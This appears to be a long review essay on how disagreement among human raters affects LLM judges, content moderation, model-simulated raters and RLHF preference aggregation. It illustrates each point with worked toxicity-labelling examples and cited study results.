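Suppose β is 0.5. Three of the six raters who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", while the three who answered "toxic" would accept nothing else. Six of the nine raters therefore accept each answer. A developer is choosing between two judges:

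| | Forced answer | Answers accepted | Squared distance from the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine raters | "Not toxic" (majority) | "Toxic" 67%, "not toxic" 67% | – |
| First judge | "Toxic" | Both | 0.22 |
| Second judge | "Not toxic" | "Not toxic" only | 0.56 |

The last column shows the sum of the squared gaps between the judge and the raters for the two answers. For the first judge this is (1 − 0.67)² + (1 − 0.67)², or 0.22. The second judge does better on the usual check because its forced answer matches the gold label. But if a platform hides any comment that at least half of the raters could reasonably call toxic, it should hide comment C, and it would do so only if it used the first judge.

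### How much worse the chosen judges were

Guerdan and colleagues tested the usual check on 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. They used each agreement measure to choose a judge, then compared that judge with the best one available on two practical jobs, deciding which outputs to block and estimating how many outputs have a given quality. In the published version, which tested nine models, the usual methods chose judges that performed up to 31% worse than the best. An early draft, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), reported 34% with five models and a single toxicity dataset.

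The judges resolved forced choices very differently. When they rated the fluency of summaries, their β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one common measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. On other tasks, the same judge did best on both the usual measure and the practical test.

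The size of these losses is uncertain because Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets, using values of β in the range they had measured for the judges. They had to do this because existing datasets contain only forced answers. If people rarely accept a second answer, the losses would be smaller. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, but the mechanism still applies, since newer judges also have to choose one answer when the prompt allows only one.

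The remedies are fairly easy to apply, though response sets take raters more effort. Developers can add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. If they already have a large set of forced answers, they can collect both a forced answer and a response set for each item in a small sample, then use these pairs to estimate β. In the experiments, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as knowing β exactly. If they have only forced answers, they can compare the full spread of human answers with the judge's, which usually gave better choices than comparing majority labels.

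The correction assumes that all raters resolve their doubts in the same way, which may be wrong when groups differ. Unsure raters in group Y might lean towards "toxic" and unsure raters in group X towards "not toxic", and a single β would then describe neither group accurately. If all nine raters were certain of their answers about comment B, response sets would change nothing, and the developer would still have to decide how much each group's answers should count.

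### Predicting how people will split

The second use needs a model that can predict disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models predict it better when they reason before answering. They compared three conditions:

- chat models trained on human preferences, answering directly
- the same chat models, told to reason step by step first
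- reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

Ni and colleagues tested models ranging from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. They gave the models the guidelines from the original datasets and told them to consider how cultural or social context might affect people's answers. The items came from the Gab Hate Corpus, GoEmotions and a set of human preferences between chatbot replies. From each dataset, the researchers drew a random sample and a smaller set of contested items, on which between a third and a half of the raters had disagreed with the majority.

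Step-by-step reasoning improved the chat models' predictions of how raters split on contested items in 70% of comparisons. But the reasoning models beat the chat models in only 18%, and making them reason for longer helped little. Reasoning itself is therefore probably not the cause. Ni and colleagues suspect that the cause is the reasoning models' training, which rewards finding the one right answer. They read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and a chat model gave different predictions. In 85% of these, the reasoning model focused on the guidelines, as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the chat model took people's different backgrounds into account.

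The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual share of raters on contested items, so lower is better. ModernBERT is a much smaller model that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of human labels.

| Task | ModernBERT | Best chat model | Best reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference between chatbot replies | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Hate speech | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Positive emotion | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
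| Negative emotion | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

These gaps are larger than they look. The true share on every contested item was between one-third and two-thirds, so always answering "50%" would be wrong by at most 0.167. That would have beaten the best chat model on at least three of the five tasks and the best reasoning model on all five. The comparison is a little unfair, since the models were not told that every item was contested. Always answering "50%" would also be useless for finding contested comments.

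Ni and colleagues measured how well the models could predict disagreement among human raters on the random samples. For hate speech, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.46 for the best language model and 0.55 for the best small model trained on human labels. For chatbot replies, the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.02, respectively. A developer could use predictions as accurate as those for hate speech to decide which comments to send to human raters, but would miss many of the contested ones.

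The quality of a model's predictions also depends on how a developer asks for them. On contested items, asking directly for the percentage of raters who would say "toxic" worked better in 98% of comparisons than asking ten times for the most likely answer and counting the results. Asking repeatedly worked better for predicting the majority label. Using a larger model also improved predictions of the majority label more reliably than predictions of how raters would split, much as Ruiz and colleagues found with video posts.

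The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and current ones may predict disagreement better. But current models are also trained heavily on problems with checkable answers, and Ni and colleagues suspect that this training makes such predictions worse. A model that scores higher in mathematics may therefore be no better at predicting disagreement.

### Answering as a member of a group

Another approach, demographic prompting, is to describe a person to the model, for example by age, gender and ethnicity, and ask how that person would label an item. By changing the description, a developer can simulate a panel of any make-up, including people who would be hard to recruit.

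Indirect evidence suggests that demographic details help little. They made almost no difference to the winning system in the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition, or to Orlikowski and colleagues' predictions for unfamiliar raters. In both cases, researchers had first trained the model on other people's labels. A model without that training has even less to go on, only a general impression of the group, which may be a stereotype.

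Demographic prompting can also exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose 60% of group Y and 40% of group X would call a comment toxic. If a developer asks a model for the most likely answer from a member of each group, the correct answer is "toxic" for group Y and "not toxic" for group X. If the developer repeats the question for 100 simulated members of each group, all 100 in group Y will call the comment toxic and none in group X will. The difference grows from 20 percentage points to 100, even though the model gave the best possible answer every time. Asking what share of each group would call the comment toxic would avoid this, but the model would have to estimate those shares accurately.

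### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project of the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tests newer models on a different kind of judgement. AI safety researchers often have to choose between projects before anyone knows the results, and *TASTE* tests whether models make the same choices as experienced researchers.

Baig and colleagues used a model to write proposals and had four researchers score each group of them from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. At first, their preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time. After discussion, and counting only preferences that researchers were strongly confident about, agreement rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers in different pairs, who had not talked to each other, so the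 rise is not simply due to researchers giving in to their partners. Some researchers had misread a proposal the first time, while others disagreed about whether a technique would work.

The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement on these pairs at 77%. A more conventional measure gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 scored narrowly above chance, while every other model, including some of the strongest at general tasks, scored within the range that guessing could produce.

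Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap. On 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions, Fable 5 matched the experts 69% of the time. When both proposals answered the same question, there was some evidence that models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it.

These scores measure agreement with experts, which may differ from good judgement. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. The test also leaves out the pairs on which experts disagreed most, so 77% overstates how well one expert's opinion would predict another's in ordinary work. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that the experts in *TASTE* had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model had produced little reasoning and could not search the web. Given more time, the experts and the model might have chosen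 differently.

*TasteVal* (October 2026) is a useful comparison because it tests research judgement on experiments with measurable results. The best model beat the expert baseline. Models may be worse at judgements that nobody can check, perhaps because developers can't easily train them on such judgements. Alternatively, the experts' preferences in *TASTE* may be a poor guide to which research is better. The two results don't settle which explanation is right, but they show that a model can beat experts on questions with a known result and still be a poor substitute for their opinions.

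### People who check a model's labels

Many teams have a model suggest a label and a person confirm or change it. Munir and colleagues describe a broad shift towards this practice and cite several studies in which it led to anchoring. People were significantly more likely to accept a plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They do not estimate the size of the effect, which probably depends on the pay, the time allowed and how plausible the suggestion looks.

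Anchoring matters most when no answer is clearly right, because a rater who sees two reasonable labels has little reason to reject the one the model suggested. Suppose a model suggests "toxic" for comment A and "not toxic" for comments B and C. When the nine raters worked alone, 21 of their 27 answers matched the model's. If half of the six dissenting answers changed after raters saw the suggestions, 24 would match. The model's apparent agreement with people would rise from 78% to 89%, and inter-rater agreement would rise too. A developer could easily take both increases as signs of better labels.

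To detect this, a developer can hide the suggestions for a random sample of items and compare the answers given with and without them. The sample has to be large enough to include contested items. Munir and colleagues point out that when models produce millions of labels, people can check only a small fraction of them. They also warn of a feedback loop in which developers train new models on labels that earlier models produced or approved, and unusual human opinions gradually disappear from the data.

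### Cost, consistency and written criteria

The strongest argument for model raters is their low cost. Huang and colleagues, whose study of emotional support appeared earlier, obtained about 17,800 judged conversations for roughly $541, or three cents each. A crowdworker might charge more than that to label one sentence. At this price, a developer can test every new version of a chatbot and repeat the test after changing the instructions. Models can also read abusive material that would distress a person.

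Consistency can be a second advantage. A judge's repeated scores for the same conversation varied about 15 times less than scores from different judges. The combined scores of five judges from different families had a reliability of 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that model judges can be inconsistent with themselves across several text-generation tasks, so developers should measure repeatability on their own task. Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that running one judge many times is a poor way to find its errors, because scores vary mostly between judges.

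Written criteria make models even more consistent. When Huang and colleagues rewrote a rubric so that judges had to count specific things, the spread between strong judges' scores fell by 85%. A weak judge hardly improved, which suggests that it could not apply even a clear rule. Scoring against such a rubric is what Röttger and colleagues described as prescriptive annotation, and a model is a reasonable candidate for it.

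A rule that models can apply consistently may still be a bad measure. Model judges might all count the same number of pieces of advice in a reply, but a reply with no advice can still be cold and unhelpful. In Huang and colleagues' study, the correlation between the judges' scores and human ratings is weak (about 0.40), and it falls to 0.15 under a stricter calculation that accounts for the many tied ratings. The human ratings are imperfect, since the people who gave the support rated their own work and mostly gave themselves high marks. Low agreement with these ratings therefore does not prove that the judges are wrong, though it leaves little evidence that their scores are accurate.

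### Whether a model has standing to say what offends

Some critics would object even to accurate model raters. When a member of group Y says that a comment is insulting, they are reporting their own reaction, and other people normally have to take that report seriously. A model's label is at best a prediction of what someone else would say, because the model has no reaction of its own to report. On this view, a platform that replaces group Y's raters with a model has stopped listening to the group.

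Defenders can answer that human raters often lack standing too. A member of group X who labels comment B is also guessing how it affects group Y, and a paid moderator can apply a company's policy without being offended by anything. This is a good reply where the label is supposed to follow a written rule. It also shows that the objection is about who takes part, so it still applies to a developer who hires nine people from group X.

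The reply does not work where the label is meant to record how people feel. If "toxic" means "insulting to members of group Y", the evidence is what those members say, and a model's answers are useful only as far as they match. A word that group Y accepts today may also become an insult next year, and a model trained on older text would not reflect the change. A developer could use a model to predict group Y's reactions to a million comments, but would have to keep asking members of group Y to check the predictions.

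## How a system should act when its raters disagree

A platform that could predict exactly how both groups would react to comment B would still have to leave it up or take it down. A chatbot asked about the comment would still have to give one reply. Developers can turn divided answers into a single action in several ways, which differ mainly in who decides and who does the extra work.

| Method | Who decides about comment B | Main cost |
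|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The larger group of raters | Group Y loses whenever group X is united |
| Simulated jury | Whoever chooses the make-up of the jury | Detailed data about raters, and errors in their predicted votes |
| Personal settings | Each reader, for their own screen | Users' time |
| Human review | Moderators | Staff time and delay |
| Precedent | Whoever decided similar cases | Old mistakes carry over |
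| Written policy | Whoever writes the rule | Long discussions, and gaps in the rule |

### Jury learning

Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, start with a model that predicts how each rater in a dataset would label a new comment. The operator of the system, such as a moderator, then specifies the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men. For each comment, the software follows four steps:

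1. Pick raters at random from the dataset to fill the seats.
2. Predict each juror's answer, and combine the answers by majority vote or, for scores, by averaging.
3. Repeat this for 100 juries of the same make-up.
4. Report the verdict of the median jury, and how often the juries disagreed.

Taking the median limits the effect of an unusual jury. The operator can also vary the jury by subject, for instance by giving women more seats when a comment concerns women's rights.

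Suppose the model predicts everyone's answers correctly, and the operator asks for three jurors from group X and three from group Y, which has only three members. Every jury then includes everyone in group Y, but the jurors from group X vary.

| Comment | "Toxic" votes out of six | Median verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Always 6 | Toxic, 6–0 |
| B | Always 3 | Tied, 3–3 |
| C | 1 in 20% of juries, 2 in 60%, 3 in 20% | Not toxic, 2–4 |

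Giving the groups equal seats on the jury distinguishes comment B from comment C, which majority vote and soft labels could not do. But the verdict on comment B now depends on how the operator breaks ties. If group X had one fewer seat, the jury would call comment B toxic by three votes to two.

Gordon and colleagues trained their jury model on 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 raters had scored from 0 to 4 for toxicity. Its predictions of individual scores were wrong by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary model that gives one prediction per comment. The ordinary model was less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. The jury model's average errors for these groups were 0.65 and 0.62.

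They then asked moderators of online communities to design 12-seat juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed the choices of 16 of them. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-white jurors in the dataset, and 31.5 times the proportion of non-binary jurors. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions, which other researchers quote as 14%. Most of that change may come from the new juries, but the comparison also changed the type of model, so some decisions might have changed even with juries that resembled the original raters.

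Critics can object that an operator can decide the verdict by choosing the jury, for example by filling the seats from group X to keep comment B up. Gordon and colleagues accept that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist model. They reply that ordinary classifiers already have a jury that nobody deliberately chose, and that in their dataset this jury was 74% white. They recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries and let the public try out others.

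This is a good reply to the charge of manipulation, since outsiders can criticise a published choice more easily than a hidden one, but publishing the choice does not oblige a company to listen to them. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a platform could use juries to avoid taking a position and to escape blame. That would be a poor excuse, because the jury's votes are only predictions of how raters would judge a comment they have never seen.

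### Letting each user choose

If a platform lets users set their own filters, members of group Y can hide comment B while members of group X still see it. Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* that 52.4% of 983 American adults surveyed preferred a personal setting to a platform-wide rule for handling hate speech. They also interviewed 24 social media users who tried word filters, an on-off switch for toxicity and two kinds of slider on a simulated feed. Many hesitated to choose strict settings because they feared missing relevant posts or wanted to hear other people out. Participants also wanted clearer definitions, since users have to guess what a slider marked "toxicity" covers, much as raters have to guess what a vague instruction means.

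Filters also take work to set up. In 2021 Intel demonstrated Bleep, a tool with sliders for categories of abuse in video game voice chat, such as misogyny. Critics objected to treating racism as an adjustable setting and to making users do the filtering. A trans woman who plays online games welcomed Bleep as easier than muting abusive players one by one.

Software can reduce this work by learning from what people flag. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) describes a system with a separate threshold for each of ten qualities, such as insult and dehumanisation. New users start with the population's median thresholds, which the system gradually adjusts to their own preferences. If the median user resembles group X, a new member of group Y would have to see and flag several comments like B before the system began to hide them.

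A personal filter leaves abuse visible to everyone else. In *Ignorance is not Bliss*, Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025) discussed filters for ableist comments, meaning comments that express prejudice against disabled people, with 23 disabled social media users. Most preferred to filter by type of abuse rather than by intensity. They also favoured warnings over removal, because a warning let them decide whether to look. Some wanted the platform to show the same warnings to everyone, so that other users would learn what ableism is.

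Personal filters can therefore protect abusers, because a filtered comment stays up, its author faces no consequences, and its target may not know what others are reading. Not knowing about a death threat could be dangerous, and Heung and colleagues suggest that filters notify users about such threats. Defenders of filters can reply that platforms often fail to remove ableist abuse, so a filter at least spares people from reading it. That is a reason to offer filters alongside platform-wide rules. Several users whom Jhaver and colleagues interviewed likewise thought that platforms and lawmakers shared responsibility for moderation.

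### Sending the case to people

A model can also abstain when it is unsure. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) proposes this for highly subjective items, so that the model answers only where people would largely agree. But a platform still has to show or hide a comment while it waits for a person to decide.

When one person decides a case, the outcome may depend on who is on duty. In one study, moderators who judged the same comments from a large Reddit community disagreed on 23% of them. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built *Venire*, a tool that predicts each moderator's vote from records of past decisions. When it predicts a split, it recommends that several moderators vote on the case. In one version, the moderators cannot see each other's votes until they have cast their own.

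On a large toxicity dataset, sending a third of cases to a panel made decisions almost as consistent as sending every case. With panels of three, this would average 1.7 reviews per case instead of three. On a smaller dataset, where online workers applied a real community rule, 60% of cases had to go to a panel, an average of 2.2 reviews per case. The tool can only find disagreements within the existing team. If all the moderators came from group X, it would predict that they would agree about comment B and would not recommend a panel.

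Disagreement among raters does not by itself determine whether a human review is worth its cost. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) gives an example in which leaving up a toxic comment costs 5 units, removing a harmless one costs 1, and a human review costs 0.5. If p is the share of raters who call a comment toxic, the expected cost is 5p for leaving it up and 1 − p for taking it down.

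| Share who say "toxic" | Leave up | Take down | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Leave up |
| 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | Review |
| 33% (comments B and C) | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | Review |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Take down or review |
| 100% (comment A) | 5.00 | 0 | 0.50 | Take down |

A review helps most when about one rater in six calls a comment "toxic". It doesn't help when raters are evenly split, because leaving the comment up is then so risky that the platform might as well take it down without a review.

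Yadav tested an inexpensive commercial model on 142,658 comments. The model's own confidence did not identify which comments had divided the raters (an AUC of 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing). Asking the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, and measuring how uncertain its answers were, identified disputed comments much better (0.75), but this advantage disappeared on a second dataset, about hate speech. The model's own confidence was the better guide to which reviews would save money, while the six-question method was hardly better than choosing comments at random.

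A platform therefore has to decide whether its reviewers are there to prevent expensive mistakes or to settle questions of value. In the first case, it can calculate the costs as in the table, provided that the model's probabilities are well calibrated. For questions of value, it should send reviewers the comments that divide people, even where this does not reduce costs. Yadav acknowledges that the calculation treats a disagreement about values as if it were uncertainty about a fact. Somebody also has to choose the costs used in the calculation.

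Another way to find disputed comments is to simulate a panel. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave five copies of a language model different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and asked each for a decision and its reasons. They suggest human review when the copies give similar reasons but reach different conclusions, a pattern that may indicate a conflict of values rather than a misunderstanding.

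On 1,000 items from a hate speech dataset, a signal based on both the reasons and the conclusions of five copies had a correlation of 0.41 with disagreement among human raters. The correlation was 0.34 using only the split in the copies' votes and 0.38 using only the differences in their reasons. The improvement is modest, and all five copies may share the same blind spots.

### Precedent and written policy

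Courts in some countries decide new cases partly by following earlier ones. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) adapts this practice to moderation. Software retrieves past cases with similar wording, a person or language model marks which of them are true precedents, and the decisions in those precedents determine the decision in the new case.

They compared this with applying written guidelines in three Reddit communities and two groups of toxicity raters. Precedent was significantly more accurate in four of the five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points when people decided and by 21 to 33 points when a language model did. The precedents had to be binding, because in those four groups, people who looked through the same past cases but could then decide freely were not significantly more accurate than people who used the guidelines.

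Accuracy here means matching the group's earlier decisions or ratings. The results are good evidence that following precedent makes decisions more consistent with a group's past ones, but they do not show that those past decisions were fair. If comments like B had always stayed up because group Y was outvoted, following precedent would keep comment B up too, so a community that relies on precedent needs some way to overrule it.

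Discussing cases can also help a community write better rules. Chen and Zhang point out that online communities often use cases to draft rules and to argue about what ambiguous ones mean. According to research reviewed by Koshy and colleagues, volunteer moderators usually develop guidelines gradually, often after an incident. A disputed case can show that moderators understand a rule differently or hold different values, and policy disputes occasionally split a community.

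For comment B, members of both groups could discuss a dozen similar comments and agree that group Y may use a certain word about itself but others may not. Moderators would then need to know who wrote the comment, which the nine raters did not know. Such discussions take far too long to hold for every comment, so they suit recurring disputes. If the discussion ends without agreement, the community has to vote, which again raises the question of how many votes each group should get.

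### Training a chatbot on divided preferences

Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to score replies so that the preferred ones score higher. Further training then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If u(a) is the score of reply a, the standard reward model assumes that:

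probability of preferring a to b = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Each reply has one score, whoever is judging it, so training has to combine the views of people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that training combines these views in the same way as a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to another option, averaged over all the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of replies is equally likely to appear.

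Suppose that 55% of raters rank three replies in the order P, Q, R, and the other 45% rank them Q, R, P. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each reply to each of the others.

| Reply | Against P | Against Q | Against R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Q | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| R | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

A majority prefers P to Q, but Q wins by 1.45 to 1.10. Q may be a sensible compromise, since it is everyone's first or second choice and 45% of raters like P least. But Q wins only because the data include R, which is nobody's first choice. With only P and Q, P would win by 0.55 to 0.45.

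A group of raters that understands the system can also get its favourite reply by lying about its second choice. If the 55%, whose favourite is P, pretended to prefer R to Q, Q's total would fall to 0.90, R's would rise to 1.00, and P would win with 1.10.

Comparisons also do not record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% who need it, and the annoyance takes away one point for everyone else, including it would bring an average benefit of 1.2 points per student (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). It would still lose 80% of the comparisons.

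Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn against simply giving strong feelings more weight, because serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

One proposal is for the reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each reply, so that developers can see where people or criteria conflict. In a test on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, a standard reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The best version of the new method, which judged each reply by the low end of its range, did so for 13% and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful replies. The conflict was between two sets of instructions, so the test is weaker evidence about conflicts between groups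 of people.

Another option is to change the voting rule. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compare training methods by their distortion, which is how many times more satisfied the average user could be, in the worst case, with the best possible chatbot than with the one the method produces. In the simplest setting, standard methods have at least about twice the distortion of Nash learning, which looks for a way of replying that no alternative would beat in a majority of comparisons. Training usually also keeps a chatbot close to its original version, and under that constraint the distortion of standard methods can be far larger, or even unlimited.

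These are worst cases, so they do not show how much users of real chatbots lose. Nash learning would choose P in the example, because P beats each of the other replies by 55% to 45%. The 45% would then get the reply they like least.

### Three forms of pluralism

A chatbot does not always have to choose one view. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways for a model to reflect different views:

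- **Overton pluralism:** the model gives every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when someone directs it to.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

If a user asks whether comment B is offensive, an Overton-pluralistic model gives both groups' readings. A model that the user has steered towards group Y answers yes. A distributional model that matches the nine raters answers yes a third of the time.

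The distributional form is useful for simulating a survey but less suitable for answering one person. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names two sets of opinion poll questions that researchers use to test this form.

Overton pluralism suits open questions better. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined the answers of separate models for different communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present several perspectives. Presenting several perspectives does not settle what happens to comment B, because the platform must either remove it or leave it up.

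Steering a model can appear to work when it has not. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models could adopt the decision policies of different organisations. In one area, models made similarly accurate decisions but differed greatly in how well they followed the organisation's policy. An organisation that checked only the decisions might not notice that a model wasn't following its policy until an unusual case came up.

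*Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) tried to steer a model's replies to match each user's tolerance of toxic language without retraining the model. The experiment used PRISM, a dataset that records which chatbot replies individual users preferred. Steering adapted the replies to users' preferences, but developers still had to balance this against language quality and fairness between users. The tolerance estimates came partly from an automatic toxicity detector, which has its own biases. If the detector missed insults like the one in comment B, the estimates could wrongly classify a member of group Y as tolerant of toxicity.

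### Which minority views to serve

A method that helps a minority will help any minority, regardless of why it disagrees. Group Y might be the targets of a slur, or people who enjoy using one and object to any criticism of it. Either group could cast the same votes, and either would benefit from a chatbot that adopts its perspective or from extra seats on a jury.

Sorensen and colleagues restrict Overton pluralism to reasonable answers, but somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable. The moderators who designed juries for Gordon and colleagues gave more specific reasons for their choices. Seven mentioned a group's relevant experience or knowledge, and six mentioned whether it was marginalised or had suffered harm. By these criteria, people targeted by a slur have a stronger claim to extra jury seats than people who use it, even if the two groups are equally small.

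The operator has now decided who counts as harmed, and an opponent can object to that. But an operator who uses a majority vote also decides whose objections count, by treating every rater's answer as equally relevant. Research on fairness gives operators little help with this decision. Xu and Jurgens found that most fairness evaluations in the field describe how well models perform for different groups without judging what would be fair.

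Developers can limit what juries and personal settings decide. A platform could ban all threats and use a jury only for comments that the ban does not cover. The people affected by the ban, including both groups in the dispute over comment B, would then have a strong interest in how the platform defined a threat.
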